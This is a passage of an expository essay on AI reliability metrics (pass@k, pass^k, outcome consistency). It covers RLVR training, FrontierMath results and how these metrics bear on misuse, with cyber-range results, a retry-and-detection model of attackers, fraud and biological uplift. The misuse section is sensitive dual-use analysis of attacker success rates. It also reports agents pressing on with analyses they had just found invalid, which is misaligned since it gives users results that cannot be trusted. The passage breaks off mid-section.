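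The family scores can't show whether those wrong answers are slips or lasting weaknesses, because a family mixes repetition with changes to the question. Suppose one model has a p of 0.97 on every question. A second model always gets the same 97 percent of questions right and the other 3 percent wrong, and no two of the questions it misses are in the same family. If a tester asks each question once, the first model will get all four right in about 88.5 percent of families and the second in 88 percent. Both will get at least one right in practically every family. Yet all the variation is between attempts for the first model and between tasks for the second.

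Repeating the same question would distinguish the two models. The first would have an ordinary pass^4 of 88.5 percent and the second 97 percent. Kelly and colleagues use both ordinary pass^k and the family version. Ordinary pass^k is better for separating slips from blind spots, while the family version is useful because users don't care whether a mistake came from luck or from the wording they happened to choose.

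The scores also depend on how the questions were chosen. A seed qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This removed questions that every model always answered correctly, so the scores do not measure performance on easy questions in general. The remaining questions include some that expose persistent weaknesses and others that models rarely miss but happened to get wrong. If all five models had a p of 0.99 on a question, there would still be an 18 percent chance of at least one error in the 20 attempts. At a p of 0.95, the chance would be 64 percent.

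Despite this, the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on questions about text and symbols. The 73 percent figure depends partly on how many questions involve pictures, so it isn't a failure rate. But the smaller gain from extra reasoning time suggests that longer attempts don't easily fix perception errors.

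### Failures on every repeat

Some failures hardly vary between attempts. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI agents on 97 simulated industrial quality-control projects. The agents had to analyse factory data in stages and check at each stage whether the results allowed the next step.

In 18 of the tasks, the data show that the production process is unstable. The usual index of how well the process stays within its limits then means little, so the agent should *divert*, looking for the causes of the instability instead of calculating the index. Across 234 first attempts at these tasks, 13 agents took this route only 6 times, and 4 of those were by the same agent. In 216 attempts, the agent calculated the index anyway.

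On these 18 tasks, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero. That score alone is weak evidence of a persistent failure, because an agent with a 30 percent chance of success on each attempt would also score zero 61 percent of the time. The first attempts are stronger evidence, because their average success rate was under 3 percent, which leaves almost no room for variation, and 92 percent of the attempts contained the same mistake.

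A user who retried one of these tasks would therefore usually get the same error. The agents often had the information they needed to avoid it. In 174 of the errors across the whole benchmark, the agent correctly reported a result that ruled out the next analysis, then performed that analysis anyway. These errors reflected a strong tendency to continue. At matched points in the work, agents made the right choice 92 percent of the time when they should have continued, but 19 percent of the time when they should have stopped or changed course.

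The scoring is strict, since a forbidden calculation counts as a failure even if the agent leaves it out of the final report. Quality-control experts reviewed 32 of these failures from across the benchmark and found that 17 of the reports relied on invalid results. The other 15 either withheld the result or used an acceptable alternative. The low scores are therefore a better measure of what agents calculated than of what they concluded.

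A failure that persists on every repeat can still be easy to change. Peng and colleagues added an instruction saying that a justified decision to stop would count as completing the task. GPT-6 Astra's share of correct choices then rose from 23 to 79 percent when it should stop or divert, but fell from 82 to 67 percent when it should continue. Most other agents changed much less. Astra's success probability was stable under the original instruction but depended on the instruction it was given.

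### What counts as the same task

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) used the OSWorld benchmark to study agents that operate a desktop computer. One agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78 percent of tasks and all ten times on about 36 percent, so its results were mixed on roughly 42 percent.

Researchers first tried to remove the randomness from the models' choice of words by using temperature zero and software that kept the arithmetic the same whatever the server's load. Pass^3, the rate at which a model succeeds on all three attempts at a task, rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for one model and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for another, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for a third. All three models had a lower pass^3 than pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, so their results still varied between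 attempts.

Part of the remaining variation came from unclear instructions. A request may have two reasonable readings, only one of which the automatic check accepts, and an agent may choose a different reading on each attempt. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the check required, the GPT-5 agent's pass@1 rose from 57.6 to 68.1 percent and its pass^3 from 45.4 to 57.6 percent. The new instructions used information from the checking program, so they may have made some tasks easier as well as clearer. Even so, an unclear request is a different problem from a model that sometimes makes mistakes, and a user can often clarify the request.

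In one comparison, cosmetic differences in the desktop between attempts also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2 to 55.7 percent. A tester who changes the desktop between attempts will count this effect as attempt variance, while one who treats each desktop as a separate task will count it as task variance. If both use the same mix of conditions, they will find the same total variance but divide it differently.

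What should count as variation between attempts depends on the decision the estimate is for. Thinkingbox-Bench lets the simulated user's wording change between attempts, so a company can use its attempt variance to estimate how much results vary when customers phrase the same request differently. To measure the variation from the model alone, the company would have to hold the user's replies fixed. Both estimates are useful, as long as nobody presents one as the other.

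### What an average hides from users

Most users see only an average score, not these splits, and have to decide whether to trust the system with their particular task. Gans's economic model describes this situation. In the model, a system's knowledge is strong at unevenly spaced points and weaker in the gaps between them.

In that model, the user gains 1 − σ²/q from using the system on a task and zero from not using it. Here σ² is the expected squared error in the answer, and q is larger when mistakes do little harm or are easy to check. A *blind* user knows only the average error and must use the system for every task or for none. A *calibrated* user knows the error on each task and can choose to use the system only on tasks where σ² is below q.

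Gans illustrates the difference with a bridge made of equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80 percent of the distance on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. A blind walker who can tolerate an average of up to 6 metres should stay off, even though the engineer's average of 5 metres is within that limit. A walker who can see the pylons can keep to the short spans.

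The difference between 5 and 6.8 metres is an example of the *inspection paradox*, in which people meet large gaps more often than they would expect from counting the gaps. The paradox applies to benchmarks that give each region of knowledge equal weight, as the engineer does with each span. A benchmark that sampled tasks in proportion to how often users bring them would already give the long spans the right weight. Its average would be right, but users still couldn't tell from that average which tasks were safe.

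Adding pylons does not necessarily help with that. If a developer doubles the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, so the system is better everywhere. But a user still covers 80 percent of the distance on the longer spans. Gans uses this to explain how average scores can rise while surprising failures continue.

In Gans's model, a system with the same knowledge gives the same best guess every time, so all the unevenness lies between tasks. This makes a map of the system's strengths very valuable, but a map is less valuable where attempts vary. Suppose a user gains 1 from a right answer and loses 3 from a wrong one, so the system is worth using only on tasks where its chance of a right answer is above 75 percent. A system with a 65 percent chance on every task is never worth using, even with a perfect map. If another system always succeeds on 65 percent of tasks and always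 fails on the rest, a user with a perfect map can avoid the failures and gain an average of 0.65 per task. A user who knows only the 65 percent average can't tell the two systems apart.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 lie between these extremes. With these payoffs, a blind user would lose an average of 0.34 per task with Opus 5 and 0.39 with GPT-5.4, and should use neither. Although the two models have similar averages, a user who knew which tasks each had passed on all 20 attempts could rely on Opus 5 for 48 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.4 for 25 percent. The models could still fail some of these tasks on later attempts, since a task with a p of 0.86 would produce 20 passes in a row about 5 percent of the time.

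Users can also learn from experience which tasks an AI does reliably, which Gans calls *mastery*. In his model, this is slow when there are many kinds of tasks and success on one is weak evidence about similar ones. Variation between attempts makes it slower. With Opus 5, one success is usually a good guide to how the same task will go next time, but with Kimi-K3 a user needs several attempts at each task to learn as much. A user may also mistake one lucky success for evidence that the AI is reliable at that task.

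A developer could give users much of the missing information by running each task twice and publishing how often the two results differ. By the calculation above, the results would differ on about 8 percent of the Thinkingbox-Bench tasks for Opus 5 and 19 percent for GPT-5.4.

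## Whether occasional success turns into reliable success

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has already produced the right answer, so perhaps it only needs to learn to produce it more often. If that is usually possible, a model's pass@k today predicts how well later models will do on a single attempt. The prediction fails if many rare successes never become regular, or if later models improve mainly on problems that no earlier model solved.

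### How training makes rare answers common

The main method for making rare successes regular is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model attempts a problem several times, and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Nobody shows the model a solution. The model before this training is called the *base model*.

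GRPO, a common version of the method, scores each attempt by taking its reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong), subtracting the group's average reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight is right, it scores about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, so training strongly reinforces the single success. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every attempt scores 0 and the problem has no effect on the model.

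Training can reinforce a rare success only if the success occurs during training, and it may never occur. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 57 percent of the time. If the chance is 0.1 percent, that falls to 0.8 percent, and even 20 rounds of eight attempts would produce a success only about 15 percent of the time.

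### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training lets models solve anything they couldn't already solve occasionally. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

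They also followed one smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, through its training on competition mathematics:

| Training steps | pass@1, practised problems | pass@256, practised problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

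On the new problems, the base model's pass@1 was 58.9 points below its pass@256. Training closed about 31 percent of that gap, compared with 57 percent of the corresponding gap on the practised problems and 68 percent on MATH500, an easier set. A high pass@256 showed that there was room to improve, but it was a poor guide to how much of the gap this training would close. Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps. After that, the model mainly got better at the problems it was practising.

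Scores alone don't show whether the two models solve the same problems, so Yue and colleagues listed the problems each one solved at least once. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not.

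A problem can drop off such a list without becoming impossible for the model. If the success rate per attempt falls from 0.003 to 0.001, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts falls from 95 to 64 percent. The lists are good evidence that training made some rare successes rarer, but they can't show that it eliminated them.

Yue and colleagues went further and argued that the base model already contains all the trained model's lines of reasoning. In a check of only two problems, the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests it might have written them itself. They also found that *distillation*, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve. A model can therefore gain abilities in training, and their criticism applies to RLVR as people practised it in early 2025.

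### Lucky answers and longer training

One reply is that base models do well when given many attempts partly by guessing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave credit only when both the final answer and the reasoning were correct. On this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

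They also explain why checking only answers can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to a right answer 90 percent of the time and faulty reasoning 20 percent of the time, sound attempts will earn above-average rewards and faulty ones below-average rewards, so training favours sound reasoning without inspecting it. This is only true on average, because training also reinforces faulty reasoning whenever it happens to reach the right answer.

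Another language model judged the reasoning, with some checks by hand. A lenient judge would probably have helped the base model, because more of its solutions are flawed, but a judge might also be biased toward the style of reasoning that training produces. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found sound reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They also saw base models overtake trained ones on programming tasks, where a guess is unlikely to pass all the tests.

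A second reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon and trained models on only one subject. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a small model for much longer on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and following instructions. The model's pass@1 rose, partly because it learned the required answer format, though it made little progress on some of the harder puzzles. Gains in pass@1 can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect them. In the table above, longer training on a single subject lowered pass@256, so any benefit probably depends on the wider range of tasks.

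### Evidence from 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits much of the evidence on both sides. A slight increase in p, the chance that a single attempt solves a given problem, raises that problem's pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much, which is almost nothing once p is well above 1/k. A problem that the model solves in one of eight attempts probably has a pass@256 close to 100 percent already, so training on it can make success more reliable but can't noticeably raise pass@256. But the same updates narrow the range of approaches that the model tries, including on other problems, where a rare approach may have been the only one that worked.

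Their own training run fits this account. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but the trained model failed all 256 attempts on a larger number that the base model had solved. A fall in the total can therefore hide real gains. The newly solved problems may not have been beyond the base model, though, because a model with a 0.002 chance of solving a problem on each attempt still has a 60 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

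The study's most informative experiment changed the training itself. Updating the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both hard benchmarks, while training on problems the model already solved more often tended to lower it. This is better evidence about the cause than a comparison of finished models, which may differ in many ways. On OlympiadBench, one of the two benchmarks, a refined version of the method raised pass@1 from 28.5 to 37.1 percent and left pass@256 at 78.5 percent. Ordinary GRPO reached a pass@1 of 39.6 percent, so the method that kept the rare successes was slightly less reliable on a single attempt. These results come from models with about 7 billion parameters and a single set of training problems.

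*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often the base model solves them and similarly predicts that the losses fall mainly on "boundary" problems, where right answers are rare. Performance can't fall much on problems that the base model never solves. In the paper's simplified model of training, the system can converge on a common wrong approach before it samples the rare right one.

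The decline isn't inevitable. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a one-billion-parameter model through training on grade-school mathematics. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent and its pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. They still think that training mostly brought out what the model already knew, partly because simple tests for signs of reasoning errors in its internal activity worked no better after training.

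On long tasks, it is also hard to distinguish making success more reliable from adding an ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it completes the chain about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises its success on each step to 90 percent, it completes the chain 12 percent of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, yet it now sometimes solves a problem that it almost never solved before. Pass@k on long problems can therefore miss abilities that a model could gain by becoming more reliable at each step, while pass@k on the separate steps might reveal them.

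### Which problems later models solved

These experiments follow one model through one round of training. A forecast about future systems also has to allow for larger models, new data and better tools. The best test would be to list every problem that any current system has ever solved, then see which ones later systems solve.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) counts the FrontierMath problems that AI models had solved at least once. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers are usually large integers or complicated expressions, so guessing rarely works. Its main part, Tiers 1–3, then had 290 private problems. The best single run, by OpenAI's GPT-5, solved 29 percent of them. GPT-5 solved 46 percent at least once over 32 runs, and all the models Epoch AI had on record solved 57 percent between them over 127 runs.

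Returns diminished with repetition. Going from one GPT-5 run to two added 5.4 points, while going from 16 to 32 added 1.5. Epoch AI also picked ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 failed all 100 further attempts at each. From the trend, Epoch AI guessed that all these models together would solve less than 70 percent of the full problem set, even with unlimited attempts. It proposed judging later models by where they improved, with gains on previously solved problems indicating greater reliability and gains on unsolved ones indicating new abilities.

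Single-attempt scores soon reached the level of GPT-5's repeated attempts. GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 40.3 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 for science and math*, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50 percent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. These totals are consistent with rare successes becoming regular, but they don't show which problems the models solved.

Tier 4, a separate set of still harder problems, provides that detail. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in autumn 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. By then, models had solved nine of the problems at least once. That number had reached 13 when Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 (85 percent) and 4 of the 35 that no model had solved before (11 percent).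 GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 18 of the 48, and Epoch AI counted only one of those 18 as a problem no model had solved before.

So the list predicted well which problems new models would solve next, though it covered few problems and a short period. But problems that have already been solved are probably easier, so even an unrelated new model would do better on them. The list's accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the new models built on the old ones' rare successes. And more than a quarter of GPT-5.2 Pro's successes were not on the list.

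By mid-2026 the scores were far higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The 2025 list seems to have failed decisively, because even if Fable 5 solved every problem on it, at least 80 of the model's roughly 250 successes on Tiers 1–3 must have been on other problems.

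But the benchmark had changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all problems, correcting 123 in Tiers 1–3 and removing 5. The 2025 estimate had allowed for errors in 10 percent. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings mostly the same. The checker may therefore have rejected correct solutions to some problems that looked out of reach in 2025, and more attempts would not have changed that. Without rescoring the old answers against the corrected key, nobody can tell how many of Fable 5's extra successes reflect new ability.

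### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues, mostly at Princeton University, measured whether reliability improved as models became more capable. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after leaving out 24 that contained errors. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where its developer allowed that setting.

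Their measure of whether an agent keeps getting the same result is *outcome consistency*:

outcome consistency = mean of (2p − 1)².

For a single task, the variance between attempts is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of (2p − 1)². The average score across tasks is therefore 1 minus four times the average attempt variance. Using the earlier estimates for Thinkingbox-Bench, Claude Opus 5 would score about 0.84 and GPT-5.4 about 0.61.

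With only five attempts, the researchers have to use the observed success rate in place of p, which makes erratic agents look steadier than they are. A task with a p of 0.5 should score 0 but scores 0.2 on average.

Consistent failure also scores highly under this formula. An agent that always fails a task scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, and success rates of 0.1 and 0.9 both score 0.64. If a model improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score falls from 1 to 0, and it returns to 1 only when the model solves the task every time. Outcome consistency shows whether results are predictable, but reports should always give the success rate with it.

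This matters for one of the study's most surprising results, that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run. Smaller models may instead be failing the hard tasks every time. Pass^k would help separate these explanations because it gives no credit for consistent failure. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the study's website, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model, so the inconsistency isn't just a product of the formula.

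The study's main finding is that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy climbed. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. "Reliability" has its wider meaning here, and the overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results).

The consistency score also covers how similar an agent's actions and costs are from run to run, so outcome consistency makes up only a third of it and a ninth of the total. If outcome consistency rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the overall score would rise by only about 0.03. Most models also had little room to improve in robustness to tool failures and changed formats, because they were already close to the maximum. The flat overall trend is therefore weak evidence about repeated success. The separate results for outcome consistency are better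 evidence, and these stayed low and didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks even in the newest models.

Confidence estimates and the avoidance of harmful errors improved more than consistency did. The researchers, who can't see how the companies train their models, think developers may have worked on these two deliberately. If so, consistency might also improve once developers aim for it.

The test has other limits. With only twenty-six airline tasks, a model's consistency score could easily be off by several points. Each benchmark was also run with only one scaffold. Running the agents at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they are at the settings people use. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study can't show whether the pattern holds for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

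### Whether enough ability makes reliability automatic

A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so measuring reliability separately adds little when average success is close to 100 percent. If pass@1 is m, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2m − 1)². At an average success rate of 99 percent, it must be at least 0.96, and pass^8 must be at least 92 percent. At 60 percent, however, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, so it needs to be measured separately.

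Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for perfect models but say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether their failures are predictable or random. They add that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks, so scores will stay too low to make the question irrelevant.

That last point is weaker than the others. Fixed kinds of work, such as handling refund requests, don't get harder when someone publishes a harder test, so success on them can approach 100 percent while the newest benchmark remains unsolved. The top models already score 96 to 98 percent on single attempts at Humanity's First Exam, so random failures there have to be fairly rare.

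The success rate an agent needs depends on how bad a failure would be. In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach this, but they list reasons they could be wrong, including that a straight line through the agents' reliability scores would reach 100 percent in three years.

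They don't trust the straight-line projection because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before. If so, and if raising a model's success rate from 90 to 99 percent took a year, reaching 99.99 percent would take two more.

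## Which measure bears on misuse by people

An agent that works alone in a high-stakes setting may need to be right more than 99.9 percent of the time, whereas a person who uses AI to do harm may need it to work only once. That is the usual reason for judging misuse risk by peak performance. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The person can try again after a failure.
2. Failures cost the person little.
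3. The person can recognise a success.
4. One success is enough to do the harm.

If all four premises hold, a system that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts is almost as dangerous as one that always succeeds, because 500 attempts will include at least one success more than 99 percent of the time. Misuse risk then depends on pass@k, where k is the number of attempts the person can make. But each premise fails for some crimes, which changes the right measure.

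### Retries and detection

A simple retry model shows how much a person's chance of eventually succeeding depends on whether anyone notices the failures. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability d, a defender notices the attempt before it succeeds and stops the person for good. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed, and the person can try again.

The chance of a quiet failure is 1 − p − d. To succeed on the third attempt, for example, the person needs two quiet failures and then a success, which has probability (1 − p − d)²p. Adding up the chances for every possible attempt gives

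p + (1 − p − d)p + (1 − p − d)²p + … = p / (p + d).

| Chance that a defender stops each attempt (d) | Success before being stopped, p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 33% | 71% |

With no detection and unlimited attempts, the weakest system in the table is as dangerous as the strongest. When d is 0.2, the strongest is 15 times as likely to succeed as the weakest. The overall chance of success depends only on the ratio of p to d, so doubling the chance of stopping each attempt exactly offsets doubling the chance that each attempt succeeds.

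If the person can make at most k attempts, the chance of success is

[p / (p + d)] × [1 − (1 − p − d)^k].

When d is 0, this reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^k, the pass@k formula for one task. When d is 1 − p, a defender catches every failure, so the person gets only one try and succeeds with probability p, which is pass@1. If the crime also requires m successes in a row, the probability of success is p^m, or pass^m. Any of the three scores can therefore be the right one for the same system, depending on the defences and on what the crime requires.

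Most real cases fall between needing every attempt to succeed and having unlimited free retries. Suppose someone needs five successes, p is 0.5 and d is 0.1. Quiet failures don't stop them, so the chance of getting all five is (0.5/0.6)^5, or 40 percent. The chance would be 3 percent under pass^5 and 100 percent with unlimited free retries.

The assumption that people lose little when an attempt fails can be wrong even when detection is rare. Suppose each attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and gets the person caught with probability d. If success is worth G to them and they would lose L if caught, trying is worthwhile on average when pG is greater than dL + c. For example, suppose p is 0.01, the prize is $10,000 and each attempt costs $1. Someone who would pay $1 million to stay out of prison should then give up if d is above about 1 in 10,000. This risk deters thieves, but it is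 much less effective against people who don't mind getting caught.

Stopping one person may not protect the public either. With a p of 0.01 and a d of 0.2, each person has a 95 percent chance of failing, but if a hundred people try independently, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one succeeds. For a crime where a single success would be a disaster, the relevant k is the total number of attempts by everyone.

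### When attempts aren't independent

The retry model assumes that p and d stay the same on every attempt. Attackers who learn from their failures do better than it predicts, because p rises as they learn. Defenders who notice an attempt may repair the weakness, which lowers p, or watch more closely, which raises d.

A subtler problem is that an average p may combine easy and impossible targets. Suppose 10 percent of networks have a weakness that a system finds in one attempt out of ten, and the other 90 percent have none that it can find. The average p is 0.01. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, at least one of 100 undetected attempts would succeed 63 percent of the time. Against one randomly chosen network, the figure is only about 10 percent, because repeated attempts don't help against the 90 percent of networks where the system can't find a weakness.

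The 63 percent figure applies again if an attacker moves to a different network after each failure. For a criminal who doesn't care whom they rob, trying another target works just like an independent retry on the same one, so a system that always fails on most targets and always succeeds on a few is still useful. A spy who wants one particular company's files can't switch targets.

### Breaking into computer networks

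Computer attacks fit the four premises best. An intruder who takes control of a machine can usually confirm it at once, and software can repeat an attempt with little effort.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model must break into by itself. AISI reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved range in 3 of 10. Both ranges simulated small networks without defenders, where the attacker already had a way in. The unbiased formula gives a pass@5 of 92 percent for 3 successes in 10 attempts. On an unmonitored network, pass@5 is a better guide to the danger than pass@1.

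The choice of measure hardly matters for the newest models on AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@1, pass@12 and pass^12 are therefore all 100 percent, although a system with a 78 percent chance of success per run would also succeed 12 times in a row about 5 percent of the time.

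Attempts were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) refers in its headline to the fastest of the 12 runs, which took about a third of the median time. An attacker can start 12 copies at once and stop when the first one finishes, so five hours is a fair estimate of how soon such an attacker would get in. For most other purposes, using the fastest run would be misleading.

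These tests don't measure d. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI notes that earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. On such a range, a model loses nothing by trying everything, whereas on a watched network it might not get a second attempt.

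Some evidence suggests that models have improved faster at breaking in than at staying hidden. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for their developers, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 94 to 100 percent on simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 percent on finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51 to 52 percent on evading detection. An evasion score isn't the same as d, though the two are presumably correlated. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This may be compatible with AISI's result, because Zero Energy lacked some of the defences of a well-protected company.

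A jump in average performance also matters more when attackers are likely to be detected. Claude Fable 5 could find and exploit software flaws in 88.4 percent of attempts, up from 8.8 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, according to Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*. If attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, the chance that at least one of 25 attempts with Opus 4.8 succeeds is 90 percent, slightly higher than the chance for a single attempt with Fable 5. An attacker who can keep retrying therefore mainly saves time and money by using the newer model. But if defenders stop a tenth of attempts and block the attacker from trying again, the chance of eventual success is 47 percent with Opus 4.8 and 90 percent with Fable 5.

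### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Recent attacks on real organisations largely fit the argument from cheap retries. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post about attackers who use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen the rise since September. The NCSC attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to widely available hacking tools that they can combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

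The NCSC said these tools made attackers faster and more persistent but gave them no new kind of ability, and that the weaknesses they exploited were old. Compared with unaided people, the tools search more exhaustively, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run at scale. In the terms of the retry model, k rose greatly, and p rose during each attack. A forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes.

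The agency also described the activity as "noisy", meaning easy for defenders to detect. So d is probably high today for organisations that monitor for it and close to zero for those that don't. The NCSC warned that future tools may operate more stealthily, which would lower d and make modest abilities much more dangerous.

Defenders can also retry with little effort. In Martin's earlier report, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026), NCSC chief Richard Horne points out that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. A defender who repairs a flaw before an attacker finds it lowers p for every attacker who would have tried to exploit it. But each system's owner still has to install the repair, and an attacker needs to find only one system without it.

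### Fraud

Fraud easily meets the first three premises. SCL's *The Cybersecurity Trace Brief* reports that even low-skilled criminals use AI to send more phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Most people who see through such a message just delete it. The fraudster doesn't need to judge which messages are persuasive, because a victim's reply or payment shows which messages worked. If an email provider closes an account, the fraudster can often open another, so the closure is usually a minor setback.

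The fourth premise is the exception here. One success is enough to make some money, but the total harm grows with the number of victims. If someone sends a million messages and one person in 10,000 falls for them, there will be about 100 victims. If a better model doubles the rate, there will be about 200. Pass@k, the chance of at least one victim, is practically 100 percent in both cases, even though the harm doubles. For mass fraud, the right measure is pass@1 multiplied by the number of attempts.

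Some frauds need reliability as well. A confidence trick may depend on a long conversation in which a single strange reply makes the victim suspicious. If an AI system gets each reply right 98 percent of the time, it will get through 50 replies without a mistake 36 percent of the time. At 99.8 percent, it will do so 90 percent of the time. The fraudster can still move on to other victims, but each failure wastes a whole conversation instead of one message.

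### Biological weapons

The premise that one success is enough is strongest for biological weapons, where a single success could kill a very large number of people. The other three premises are weaker here than for computer attacks. Anyone can ask a model the same question a hundred times, but laboratory work takes days or weeks, uses up materials and may attract attention. A person may also be unable to tell good advice from bad until much later.

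The best public evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could attempt each task as often as they liked. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models with their safety filters off.

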